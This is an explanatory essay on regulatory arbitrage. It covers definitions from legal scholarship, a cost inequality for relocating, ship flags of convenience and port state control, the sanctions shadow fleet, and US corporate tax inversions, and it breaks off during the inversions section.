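# Regulatory arbitrage and jurisdiction shopping: how firms escape binding rules, and what this predicts for frontier AI developers

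## What regulatory arbitrage is and when it pays

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies, without much changing its economic substance. For example, a shipowner may register a vessel in a country the vessel seldom visits. A bank may replace a shareholding with a contract that pays the same but ties up less capital. The practice limits what any one government can achieve by making a rule. It matters now for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they face binding rules in some places and not in others. How much a firm can escape depends on what the rule attaches to and how cheaply the firm can move it.

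Most later writers start from definitions of regulatory arbitrage by two legal scholars. Frank Partnoy, who revisited the idea in *The Law of Two Prices* (2019), wrote in 1997 about derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) and limited the term to financial transactions designed specifically to exploit differences between laws. Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) defines it more broadly as manipulating the structure of a deal to exploit a gap between its economic substance and its regulatory treatment. That gap may lie between two countries or within a single statute. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman 2019) uses the legal scholar Annelise Riles's names for these two cases. Jurisdictional arbitrage exploits differences between the laws of different places. It includes jurisdiction shopping, which means choosing a country, state or regulator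 for the rules it applies. Categorical arbitrage exploits differences in how the law treats two things that do the same job.

Fleischer explains why the gap is hard to close by describing a deal as a negotiation among three parties. The buyer and seller negotiate in person, but the government is represented only by statutes and regulations that it wrote beforehand and cannot normally change during the deal. The buyer and seller can therefore redraft the deal to shrink the government's share and divide the saving. This moves value from the government to them without creating any. Tax lawyers use the term "planning option" for the parties' choice between the cost of complying and the cost of restructuring.

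Regulatory arbitrage is meant to be lawful, unlike evasion, in which a firm owes a tax or needs a licence and hides the fact. Between evasion and lawful avoidance is "avoision", a word that Pollman credits to the legal scholar Leo Katz, for conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, so that a court might rule either way. Fleischer describes regulatory arbitrage as "perfectly legal". Partnoy objects that no court or agency has yet ruled on a novel structure, and the people who build it are guessing at a ruling that may come years later. Partnoy considers such a deal "alegal" at best. Partnoy seems right about novel structures, though Fleischer's phrase fits settled ones, such as selling losing shares at the end of the year to reduce a tax bill. In either case, a firm can account for the legal uncertainty by including an expected penalty in its calculations.

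The practice is much older than its name. Fleischer cites smallholders in ancient Rome who sold themselves into slavery because slaves paid no tax, then kept farming the same land under a landlord's protection. The name came from offshore finance, the business of booking loans and deposits in places with lighter rules than the customers' own countries. *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* (Murray, 2026) traces it to discussions of that business in the era of deregulation. Murray's doctoral thesis, *White shoes in gray areas* (2025), finds that it became more common in writing on financial regulation in the 1980s. In one prominent trade of the period, financiers routed Eurodollar loans (dollar loans made outside the United States) through a group of former Dutch colonies in the Caribbean. *Change, Dependency, and Regime Plasticity in Offshore Financial Intermediation* describes this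 trade and dates its peak to the mid-1980s.

Murray objects to applying the term to every legal way of avoiding rules since antiquity, because the practice then looks eternal and readers conclude that all regulation is futile. The warning is fair, but the Roman case does not support that conclusion. In 368 the emperor Valens made it illegal to give up one's liberty in exchange for a landlord's protection from taxes, and by Fleischer's account the ban stopped people from doing so.

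### Four responses short of compliance

A firm that faces a costly rule and would rather not comply can relocate, restructure, reclassify or threaten to leave. Firms often combine these.

A firm relocates when it moves all or part of itself out of the rule's reach. The founders of Kazaa, a music-sharing program of the early 2000s, started it in the Netherlands. Pollman recounts that after litigation there, they sold it to a company incorporated in Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that then had no copyright law.

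Restructuring means changing the legal form of a deal or a corporate group while keeping its economic effect. *Regulatory Arbitrage Using Put-Call Parity* (Knoll, 2005) gives an unusually exact example from finance. It starts from a theorem about four instruments: a share, a riskless bond, a call option (the right to buy the share at a fixed price) and a put option (the right to sell it at that price). If the bond pays exactly that fixed price on the day the options expire, then on that day a share and a put are together worth the same as a call and a bond. Each pair is worth the fixed price or the share price, whichever is higher. An investor can therefore reproduce any one of the instruments with the other three, so any position that contains one of them can take at least two legal forms. If the law treats those forms differently, the investor can choose the one it treats more favorably.

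Reclassification changes the legal category of an activity without moving it. Uber, the ride-hailing company, treats its drivers as independent contractors and itself as a technology platform, which spares it the costs of having employees. Pandora, an internet radio service, bought a conventional radio station to count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, discusses securities that count as debt for tax purposes and, at the same time, as equity under the capital rules for financial firms. Cauble sees a problem when one of the two regimes has classified the instrument wrongly, but not in the inconsistency itself, since the regimes have different goals and may need different categories.

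An exit threat is a firm's warning that it will leave, or withdraw a product, if a government adopts or keeps a rule. Such a threat is easy to make, and its credibility depends on how much the firm would lose by leaving.

### Attachment points and the decision to move

Every rule applies to a firm because of some fact about the firm, such as where it is incorporated, where its people work, where it sells, how large it is, or what legal category its product falls into. That fact is the rule's attachment point. A firm escapes the rule by changing that fact, and some facts are far easier to change than others.

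Changing a firm's place of incorporation mostly takes paperwork, as does changing which company a user has a contract with. Before the European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, Facebook changed its terms of service so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, would handle the data of 1.5 billion users. Pollman notes that the Irish arrangement had itself been a way to pay less corporate tax. Moving work is harder because staff and equipment have to go too, though Amazon moved research on delivery drones to Canada and Britain when American rules on test flights were restrictive. Customers hardly move at all, so a government can make the right to sell in its market depend on compliance, wherever the firm is based. This is called market-access leverage.

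Courts, as well as legislatures, can shift an attachment point. In *Regulating Offshore Finance*, Moon (2019) documents how companies use offshore jurisdictions to opt out of American federal statutes, and attributes this to recent Supreme Court decisions about extraterritorial jurisdiction (the application of a country's law to conduct or firms outside its territory). Private plaintiffs now struggle to bring claims under those statutes even when most of the facts are American.

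The firm's choice comes down to an inequality. Moving pays when

*compliance cost saved > cost of moving + profit on lost sales + cost of lost inputs + expected penalties*

where every item covers the same period, and lost inputs means the staff, suppliers, investors and legal protections that the firm leaves behind.

Suppose a firm earns $500m a year before the cost of a new rule, 60% of it in the market of the government imposing the rule. Compliance costs $40m a year, or $200m over five years without discounting. Moving the firm's legal seat, its place of incorporation, costs $30m once.

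If the rule attaches to the firm's seat, moving the seat costs $30m and saves $200m over five years. The firm recovers its outlay in nine months and ends up $170m ahead. If the rule attaches to sales, moving the seat wastes $30m. The firm can escape the rule only by leaving that market, which forfeits $300m a year to save $40m and leaves it $1.3bn worse off over five years than if it had complied. If the rule attaches to the place where the firm does its work, moving pays only if rebuilding elsewhere, including the cost of losing staff, costs less than $200m.

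The firm, the burden of the rule and the government are the same in all three versions. A rule tied to sales would not hold this firm in a market that supplies less than 8% of its earnings, because leaving would cost it less than the $40m a year needed to comply. A small country therefore cannot do by itself what a large one can. If the $500m were revenue rather than profit, withdrawal would cost the firm only its margin on $300m of sales, and it would do better to withdraw if that margin were below about 13%.

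The same arithmetic shows whether a threat to exit is believable. This firm's threat to move its seat is believable because moving would make money. Its threat to abandon the market is believable only if the managers expect other governments to copy the rule and are willing to take a loss to discourage them.

### Why the incentive does not wear off

Ordinary arbitrage closes the price gaps it profits from. If the same good sells for one dollar in one market and two dollars in another, traders buy it in the first and sell it in the second until the prices differ by no more than the cost of trading. Economists call this the law of one price. Partnoy argues that regulatory arbitrage instead follows a "law of two prices."

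For example, a financial institution that owns a share trading at $100 must hold extra capital to absorb losses. Holding that capital costs 1% of the share's value, so the position costs $101 in all. A derivative with the same gains and losses has a capital cost of only 0.5%, so it costs $100.50. The 50-cent gap comes from the capital rule, not from mispricing that trading could correct, so it will remain until the rule changes. Partnoy points to currencies that trade at different prices inside and outside a country with exchange restrictions, where the gap has persisted even in deep and liquid markets.

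Partnoy allows that a share with a 1% charge and a derivative with a 0.5% charge could be seen as different goods, but says the point about trading still holds. A more serious difficulty is that if the derivative is cheaper, everybody should switch to it, leaving only one price. Partnoy replies that some people never switch, because people differ in their scruples and in their guesses about future penalties, and many are poorly informed or trade in a separate part of the market.

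The hundredth institution to switch saves the same 50 cents as the first. Nothing in the market uses up the opportunity, so institutions have an incentive to arrange their affairs around a rule for as long as the rules differ, which is a problem for governments.

### What holds firms back

There are so many such differences that it is natural to ask, as Pollman does, why there is not more regulatory arbitrage. Fleischer lists legal, transactional, professional, ethical and political constraints.

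Legal constraints are the anti-avoidance provisions that legislators write into statutes, such as tests of whether a deal has any economic substance apart from the saving. They affect the last term of the inequality. Suppose there were a 25% chance that a court would disregard the example firm's move of its legal seat and charge it the $200m it had saved plus a $100m fine. The expected penalty would be $75m, which would reduce the gain from $170m to $95m, making the move less attractive but still profitable.

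Transaction costs are the business constraint on regulatory arbitrage, and Fleischer's main interest. For example, a company that incorporates in Bermuda rather than Delaware to save tax accepts weaker oversight of its managers. Complicated structures also make managers harder to monitor. Fleischer cites research finding that aggressive tax planning raises the value only of well-governed firms. Start-ups, family businesses and small firms face higher barriers to arbitrage, so they bear more of the regulatory burden, while broad areas of antitrust, banking, securities and tax law become in effect optional for sophisticated clients.

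The professional constraint (a law firm's concern for its reputation) and the ethical constraint (a lawyer's own scruples) look weak, and Fleischer concedes that they may be almost trivial in practice. The political constraint may even help a firm with friends in government, because congressional staff and agency lawyers often settle how the law will treat a new kind of deal by talking with the lawyers who designed it. Fleischer's evidence for how deals take shape includes interviews with about a dozen New York lawyers, all of whom Fleischer already knew, and these are offered as illustration rather than data. Fleischer's list of constraints is useful for finding sources of friction, but it doesn't measure how strong they are.

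Pollman adds social licence, the public's willingness to let a company go on operating. In 2017, after a run of scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence. The company won it back on appeal the next year, for a shorter term than usual, after accepting new local management and an independent board to oversee its British operations. The authority cited failures affecting public safety and Greyball, a program that Uber companies had used elsewhere to show suspected officials a fake version of the app. It did not cite the drivers' contractor status, so the episode is less direct evidence about arbitrage than what happened in New York. In 2018 New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set a minimum wage for drivers that raised their pay by about 23% on average, which directly reduced what Uber gained by not treating them as employees. Social licence also constrains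 firms only when the public notices what they are doing, and people will not protest a change in a bank's capital structure.

Pollman's other addition, bundling, probably matters more. A place's laws come with its workers, investors, infrastructure and appeal to executives as somewhere to live. Technology firms keep starting in California despite its high taxes and costs because the state also offers skilled people, nearby capital and employment law that lets staff change jobs freely. A firm can combine one place's low tax with another's labour market only if the law allows it to separate them. The law usually allows this for a legal seat but usually not for a laboratory. Bundling is another name for the lost inputs in the inequality, and it explains why a firm may move its profits or registration abroad but keep its engineers at home.

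Arbitrage also fails when no jurisdiction has suitable rules. Taxi laws differed from city to city but obstructed Uber's business almost everywhere, so the company tried to change them. Pollman and Jordan Barry named this strategy "regulatory entrepreneurship". *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives another example, the electric scooter company Bird, which could not have grown large by operating only in cities with favourable laws. Where cities resisted, Bird often used its riders' support and its lobbyists to return under new rules.

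### Leakage, and whether arbitrage does harm

Leakage measures how much of a rule's effect arbitrage undoes. It is the rise in the regulated activity outside the rule's reach, as a share of the fall inside it:

*leakage = rise outside ÷ fall inside = 30 ÷ 100 = 30%*

if, say, a rule cuts an activity by 100 units at home and 30 of them reappear abroad. The world total has then fallen by 70. At 100% the rule has only changed the location of the activity. Governments that fear leakage may lower their standards in turn to attract or keep mobile firms, which is a race to the bottom, though how often firms really move is a separate, empirical matter.

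Fleischer, a critic of regulatory arbitrage, holds that the optimal amount of it is not zero, because some rules exist to please a lobby and leave society worse off. Avoiding such a rule does good, and a firm that pays lawyers and bankers to get around a rule also reveals roughly what the rule costs it. Partnoy gives the example of exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds whose shares trade throughout the day. They developed partly in response to costly requirements on ordinary mutual funds, such as having to price at the day's closing value. People who think those requirements are wasteful will see the newer funds as an improvement.

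The case against regulatory arbitrage begins with rules whose benefits justify their costs. Partnoy compares two economically identical transactions, Simple and Complex, where only Simple incurs a Penalty. If the Penalty equals the transaction's harm to others, switching to Complex brings back that harm and adds the expense of a more complicated deal. If the Penalty is too high, switching may be a gain, provided the saving exceeds that expense. Murray adds that good legal advice is unevenly distributed, so the savings go to those who already have most. Murray also argues that the vocabulary of arbitrage, which implies that every legal principle has a price, makes attempts to undermine the law look like innocent efforts to make it more efficient.

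Both sides agree that the answer depends on the rule. The disciplining argument overreaches because it depends on firms picking out the bad rules to escape. The inequality that governs the firm's choice does not include the harm a rule prevents. The firm in the example saves $40m a year by moving its seat, whether the rule spares other people $4m of damage a year or $4bn. Arbitrage removes rules that are expensive to obey and attach to something movable, and there is no particular reason to expect those to be the bad ones. The argument is strongest when a rule protects the firm's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere if they value the protection. When the harm falls on outsiders, nobody in the deal has a reason to object to the move.

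## Registering elsewhere: ships and flags of convenience

Most of the world's merchant ships, measured by carrying capacity, sail under the flag of a country other than their owner's. The owner chooses that country and can switch to another with little more than paperwork. A substandard ship harms its crew and the people living on the coasts it passes, but they have no say in the choice of flag.

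### Why a ship's law follows its flag

No state governs the high seas, so international law gives every ship a nationality and makes one country responsible for it. Under Article 91 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly, and each state sets its own conditions for granting its flag. Article 92 allows a ship only one flag at a time and, with few exceptions, gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas. Article 94 requires the flag state to keep a register and to exercise effective control over the ship in administrative, technical and social matters, including its seaworthiness and its crew's working conditions. A ship's flag therefore determines most of the law that applies on board.

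Article 91 also requires a "genuine link" between ship and state, but the convention neither defines the link nor sets a penalty for lacking one. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held, in a case about the tanker *Saiga*, that the requirement exists to make flag states perform their duties better, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A government that thinks a flag state is neglecting a ship may report the facts to that state, which must then investigate. The United Nations (1986) tried to define the link in a Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships, but too few states ratified it for it to take effect. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted voluntary guidelines on registration in April 2026. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* quotes the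 agency's statement that no binding international framework exists.

*Flags of Convenience* (McGill Law Journal, 1978) argued that making all ships meet minimum standards, whatever their flag, mattered much more than the dispute over the genuine link. Governments have since had more success with minimum standards.

### How an owner changes flag

A register that accepts foreign-owned ships is an open registry, and critics call its flag a flag of convenience. For example, a Greek firm that wants to move a bulk carrier from the Greek flag to the Liberian one first transfers the ship to a new company, often formed in Liberia or the Marshall Islands, that owns nothing else. This meets the registry's rules on who may own a ship and keeps creditors and accident victims from making claims against the firm's other vessels.

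The new company then applies to the registry, which may be a private business. Contractors based in Virginia run both the Liberian and the Marshall Islands registers. The company files proof of ownership and evidence that the old registry has released the ship. A classification society, a private body that surveys ships against technical standards, checks the vessel and issues safety certificates on the flag state's behalf. The owner chooses and pays the society, and also pays a registration fee and a yearly tax based on tonnage. The crew paint the name of the new home port on the stern, but the ship never has to visit that port and can keep the same route, cargo and managers.

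These charges are small compared with the value of a ship, which averages about $15m based on the fleet figures in Schuler (2026), *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption*. In exchange, the owner usually gets lower taxes, more privacy and freedom to hire a crew from any country.

American owners were using Panama's flag this way in the 1920s. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that American ships registered there kept serving alcohol during Prohibition. Before the United States entered the Second World War, American shipowners used Panama's flag to supply European allies because the Neutrality Act kept American-flagged ships out of the war zone. Liberia opened its register in 1948.

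At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia had a carrying capacity of 447 million deadweight tons, compared with 350 million for Panama and 318 million for the Marshall Islands, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Together, the three registers held about 44% of the world fleet. ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* puts the share held by the ten largest open registries at 55%.

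According to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025), 70% of the world's shipping tonnage is registered outside its owner's country. The share is 88% for Greek owners, 84% for Japanese owners and only 12% for Indonesian owners. Indonesia reserves its domestic sea trade for ships under its own flag, so an owner who leaves the register loses access to that trade.

### Inspection in port

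A ship that can change its flag cheaply still has to load and unload at a port. Under port state control, a port's authorities inspect visiting foreign ships and detain those that fall short of international standards. This attaches the rules to the port call instead of the flag, an early use of market access as leverage. European maritime authorities agreed in 1982 to coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), which Canada later joined. Other regions have similar agreements, and the United States runs its own system.

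Inspectors may board any foreign ship in port, but they concentrate on the risky ones. In the Paris MoU region, each ship has a risk profile based on its type, age, past inspections, managing company, classification society and flag. A low-risk ship can go two years or more between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship can go only about six months. If inspectors find a serious defect, they detain the ship until the owner fixes it, and the ship earns nothing while detained. Repeated detentions lead to a ban from the region's ports. Human Rights at Sea's *Paris MoU report highlights Maritime Labour Convention non-compliance* records 16,474 inspections by members in 2025, which led to 688 detentions and 19 bans.

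The flag's own rating comes from the Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List*, which covers every flag with at least 30 inspections over three years. The list compares a flag's detentions with the number expected at a 7% detention rate, allowing for chance. Panama had 5,731 inspections, so a 7% rate would have meant 401 detentions. It would be on the white list with 369 or fewer, and on the black list with more than 433. A poor rating leads to more inspections for all of a flag's ships. That gives the owners of well-run ships a reason to leave, and the registry would lose their fees.

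Inspection alone would leave a gap, because a treaty normally binds only the states that join it. An owner could escape its standards by registering in a state that stayed out. The main shipping treaties close this gap with a "no more favourable treatment" clause, which requires member states to hold visiting ships from non-member states to the treaty's standards too. MARPOL (the convention on pollution from ships) and the Maritime Labour Convention, for example, both include this clause.

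Suppose a treaty requires equipment that costs $1m, and moving to the flag of a non-member costs $50,000. Without the clause applying the treaty to non-members' ships in members' ports, the move saves the owner $950,000. With it, inspectors in Rotterdam detain the ship until it has the equipment, so the owner pays for both the move and the equipment. The move still saves money if the ship can operate profitably without calling at ports in states that have joined the treaty and enforce it.

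### What the inspection records show

The large open registries answer their critics by pointing to their inspection results. The figures below, from Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), cover 2023 to 2025 and include the Netherlands as a traditional maritime flag.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2,610 | 46 | 1.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
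| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The defence is largely right about the best open registries. The Marshall Islands' detention rate was below the average for those years, which was about 4%. The Bahamas (2.5%) and Malta (2.8%), also open registries, had about the same rates as Britain and Greece. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' trade association, scores flags on 19 criteria, and MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that none of the five largest open registries has more than one possible failing.

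Panama's case is weaker. It returned to the white list in July 2026 after several years on the grey one, which The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”* attributes to a purge of its register. But the white list is a lenient test, and Panama passed it with a detention rate nearly 50% above the average. It did better in the Asia-Pacific region, where Tokyo MOU's *Flag performance list 2025* shows 1,198 detentions in 26,416 inspections, or 4.5%. The purge is still good evidence that port inspections discipline registries. Panama also set new age limits for ships, and Lloyd's List links these and the removals to a 1.9% fall in its fleet's size. The registry depends on fees, yet it accepted a smaller fleet while trying to repair its reputation.

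Careless owners may seek out lax flags, so detention rates do not show how much a flag changes the way an owner runs a ship. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff) partly addressed this problem by modelling the number of defects inspectors found, using 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. The flag was a significant predictor alongside the ship's age and type. Differences between owners that the data did not record could still explain some of this association.

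The same study followed 874 repeat inspections and found 63% fewer defects the next time. Some of that drop may have happened without the inspections, since a ship inspected at its worst is likely to look better later, and the study had no comparison group of uninspected ships. Accidents are a better test, but the evidence on them is mixed. *Econometric analysis on the effect of port state control inspections* (Knapp and Franses, 2007) found a measurable effect of inspections on the probability of very serious casualties, but not on the probability of less serious ones.

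Port inspectors also differ in strictness. *The Global View on Port State Control* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) compared several regions and found that a ship's chance of detention depended mainly on which port state inspected it and how that state treated defects, and not necessarily on the ship's age, flag or owner. In 2025 the detention rate was 0.85% in the United States, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *2025 Port State Control Annual Report Posted* (2026), and 9.07% in the Black Sea, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. Different ships visit the two regions, so strictness explains only part of the difference. Some ships also avoid inspection altogether. Asia-Pacific authorities made a record 35,546 inspections that year but reached 19,980 of an estimated 30,046 ships, according to WorldPorts' *Record number of inspections carried out by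 Tokyo MOU in 2025*. The owner of a substandard ship can therefore gain by choosing ports as well as flags.

Port inspections do less to protect crews than to keep ships seaworthy. Health protection, medical care and social security accounted for 10% of the defects found in the Paris region in 2025, and faulty employment agreements for 1.3%, according to the Paris MoU (2026). An inspector can check whether seafarers have contracts and whether the owner is paying them, but cannot demand Greek or Japanese wages for a crew hired in a poorer country. Inspections therefore don't remove the saving on wages, which is a large part of an open registry's appeal.

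Some owners stop paying their crews and abandon them on board. Such cases reached a record in 2024, according to UNCTAD, as reported in Ship Management International's *UN report says trade policy uncertainty, geopolitical tensions and disruption*. That total covers all flags, so it doesn't show whether open registries make abandonment more common. Single-ship companies do make it easier, because an unpaid crew has a claim against a company that owns nothing but the ship.

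### Changing flag for the last voyage

The threat of detention does little to deter the owner of a ship on its way to be scrapped. The EU Ship Recycling Regulation requires ships under EU flags to use EU-approved yards. According to UNCTAD's 2025 review, there are 43 of these, with most of their capacity in Türkiye and none in South Asia. Yet Bangladesh, India and Pakistan took 84% of the tonnage sold for scrap in 2024. Yards there generally pay more for ships, partly because they use cheap labour to break them up on beaches and spend less on safety and containing waste.

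Because the regulation applies according to a ship's flag, an owner can escape it by changing the flag shortly before the ship is scrapped. Typically the owner sells the ship to a cash buyer, a dealer in ships for scrap, who registers it for its last voyage with a small registry such as Comoros or Saint Kitts and Nevis. Both are on the Paris black list, but that doesn't deter a buyer whose ship will never call at a European port again.

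The available figures give only a rough sense of scale. European companies own 34% of the world's carrying capacity, but yards outside South Asia took only 16% of the tonnage scrapped by owners worldwide in 2024. European owners were therefore sending far less tonnage to approved yards than their share of the fleet would suggest. Late changes of flag are only one reason. Many European-owned ships never had an EU flag, and owners in rich countries tend to sell ships before they grow old. Only 9% of the tonnage in developed economies was over 20 years old, against 21% in developing ones.

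The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling, in force since June 2025, applies to yards in its member states as well as to ships under their flags. Bangladesh, India and Pakistan have all joined, so changing a ship's flag does not release their yards from their duties under the convention. The convention reaches further than the EU's rules but is less strict, and it does not forbid breaking ships on beaches.

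### The shadow fleet

Sanctions on oil exporters have produced a larger group of ships that can operate without calling at most of the ports that carry out inspections. This shadow fleet consists of ageing tankers with opaque ownership that carry sanctioned oil, much of it Russian, outside Western insurance and oversight. By one estimate, it has about 1,000 ships, or 15–20% of the world's tankers (FleetLeaks, *Shadow Tankers Rise*, 2026). The ships load and unload where the authorities do not enforce Western sanctions, so European and American governments have pressured the registries instead.

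Panama and other cooperative registries removed hundreds of sanctioned ships, which then moved to smaller registries. UNCTAD's 2025 review reports that the average time between a ship coming under sanctions and changing its flag halved in 2025. Windward, a maritime data company, found that 38 tankers that Cameroon had expelled changed flag a total of 117 times in three years, or about once a year each. Re-registration must be cheap for owners to repeat it so often. After the expulsion, 24 of the 38 kept broadcasting that they were Cameroonian.

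Sailing under a false flag is fraud, so it is evasion rather than arbitrage. Some ships claim the flag of a real registry that has not accepted them, and others buy papers from fake registries with convincing websites. The IMO's list of falsely flagged ships grew from 470 at the end of 2025 (The Maritime Executive, *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*) to 587 by November 2026 (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*). When the list had 529 ships, 356 of them had no classification society (Marine Insight, *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*), so no recognised surveyor was vouching for their condition.

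The *Caroline Bezengi* shows how the cost of an accident can fall on someone other than the shipowner. The tanker, built in 2001, ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude. FleetLeaks' September 2026 account puts the clean-up at $200m to $500m. The company that owned the ship had already dissolved, the flag state had suspended its registry over fraud, and no insurer had come forward.

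A ship that flies a false flag also loses legal protections. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* explains that such a ship is legally stateless and loses the right of innocent passage, which is the right of foreign ships to cross a country's coastal waters. On the high seas, Article 110 of the Law of the Sea convention allows warships to board a ship if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that it is stateless. An EU naval force used that power to board the sanctioned tanker *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea on 1 December 2026, and confirmed that it was stateless.

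Many owners have responded by moving to a genuine flag whose state is willing to protect them. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air counted 107 tankers that had joined the Russian register since the start of 2025, most already under sanctions, according to The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched* (2026). FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Russian-flagged ships carried 36% of the oil that the shadow fleet delivered for Russia, more than ships under any other flag. It also reports that the number of shadow tankers under false flags fell from 120 to 48. The IMO's total kept rising because it covers ships of all kinds and trades.

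European states can no longer treat these tankers as stateless, and Russian warships have begun to escort them. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit*, a law article, proposes that other states refuse to recognise a flag whose government is unwilling, rather than unable, to control its ships. That would be hard to apply to a state with a navy. But using the Russian flag also has a disadvantage for Russia. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, points out that Russia had kept these ships under foreign flags to hide its connection to them and avoid direct responsibility for what they did.

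## Moving the parent company or the profits: inversions and profit shifting

The United States treats a multinational group as American if the parent company at the top is incorporated there. Each country where the group operates also taxes the profit that its local subsidiaries report. A group can change where its parent is incorporated and where it reports its profits without moving a factory. In an inversion, it puts a new foreign parent on top of a business whose owners and operations stay largely the same. In profit shifting, it reports profits in a low-tax country although the work or sales behind them happened elsewhere.

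### How an inversion works

Before 2018, American companies had an unusually strong reason to want a foreign parent. The United States taxed their worldwide profits, although it gave credit for foreign taxes and did not tax most foreign profits until the company brought them home. A group with a foreign parent generally owed American tax only on what it earned in America. Tax Notes (2020) puts the combined federal and state tax rate at 39%, the highest in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Of the other 35 members, 30 exempted the dividends a parent received from its foreign subsidiaries.

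The first known inversion was in 1983, when the engineering company McDermott International moved its tax residence from Texas to Panama but kept its headquarters in Houston. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017) counts 60 inversions from then until the end of 2015. At first, a company could invert without an outside partner by setting up a subsidiary in a place such as Bermuda and exchanging shares with it, so that the subsidiary became the parent. Since 2004, a company has usually had to merge with a real foreign business to invert.

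Suppose an American company worth $75bn merges with an Irish one worth $25bn. They form a new holding company in Ireland, and the shareholders of both companies exchange their shares for shares in the new one. The American company's former shareholders now own 75% of the Irish parent, and the American company becomes its subsidiary. The managers and staff can stay where they are.

The new parent can then lend to the American subsidiary, or the subsidiary can simply issue the parent an IOU without receiving any new money. On a $10bn debt at 5%, the subsidiary deducts $500m in interest a year from its taxable profit, which saves $175m at the old federal rate of 35%. If the parent pays Irish tax of 12.5% on the interest, or $62.5m, the group gains $112.5m a year without changing what it owes outsiders. This is called earnings stripping. Marples and Gravelle (2021), in *Corporate Expatriation,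 Inversions, and Mergers*, note that American rules limited interest deductions to half of a company's earnings but exempted companies with modest debts. The Congressional Budget Office cites research by Jim Seida and William Wempe that traced a substantial part of the gain from the 2002 inversions to internal debt.

Another kind of loan let the group use old profits without paying American tax on them. Many American companies had left large sums in foreign subsidiaries because bringing the money home would have meant paying that tax. After an inversion, a foreign subsidiary could lend the money straight to the new foreign parent, which could use it to pay dividends. Lawyers called this a "hopscotch" loan because the money skipped over the American company.

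The Congressional Budget Office estimates that inverting companies cut their worldwide tax expense from an average of 29% of earnings the year before the inversion to 18% the year after. They saved an average of $45m in the first year. Their American tax fell by $65m, but their taxes elsewhere rose by $20m because some of the profits had moved there. These averages cover only companies that made a profit in both years, and some companies' tax expense rose as a share of earnings.

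Inverting also had costs. Shareholders had to pay capital gains tax when they exchanged their shares, and the company could lose government contracts and customers. These costs may explain why inversions were rare even among the companies with the most to gain. Drug companies stood to gain because they had large foreign profits and the United States taxed many of their foreign royalties immediately. Yet the nine drug companies that had inverted by 2015 held only 3% of their industry's assets in 2011.

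### Section 7874 and the size of the partner

In 2004 Congress responded to the Bermuda deals with section 7874 of the tax code. According to the Treasury's summary in the Federal Register, the section covers a foreign company that acquires substantially all the property of an American one. The tax treatment depends mainly on how much of the foreign company the American company's former shareholders own as a result of the deal. In a merger paid for entirely in shares, their stake depends on the relative sizes of the two companies.

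| Share held by the American company's former owners | Value of the foreign partner per $100 of American company | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Up to $25 | The new parent counts as American, so the inversion saves no tax |
| 60% to just under 80% | Over $25, up to $67 | The parent counts as foreign, but the group faces penalties |
| Under 60% | Over $67 | The section does not apply |

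The main penalty in the middle band is that the group cannot use tax credits or past losses to reduce the tax due on assets it transfers out of the United States. Executives also pay a special tax on their shares and options.

Congress had in effect changed the attachment point from the parent's place of incorporation to the identity of its shareholders. A company could no longer invert through paperwork alone. It had to merge with a foreign business at least a quarter of its own size and give that business's owners a corresponding share of the merged company. Inversions to Bermuda and the Cayman Islands largely stopped.

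The law left an exception for companies with substantial business in the new home country. The insurance broker Aon and two oil-drilling companies used it to move to Britain. In 2012 the US Treasury raised the requirement from 10% of the group's worldwide business activity to 25%, which few companies could meet.

Other companies chose merger partners of the right size. When Eaton, an American manufacturer, bought the Irish-registered Cooper Industries in 2012, Eaton's shareholders were to hold 73% of the new Irish parent. Eaton expected $165m in tax savings in 2016, alongside $370m in other savings. In 2013 the drug company Actavis merged with Ireland's Warner Chilcott, and Actavis's shareholders ended up with 77% of the combined company.

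If a merger would have left the American company's shareholders owning too much of the combined company, the companies could change the proportions beforehand. They could enlarge the foreign partner by filling it with cash and securities, or shrink the American company by having it pay a very large dividend. In September 2014 the Treasury announced that it would disregard both when calculating ownership. It also began to tax hopscotch loans by companies in the middle band.

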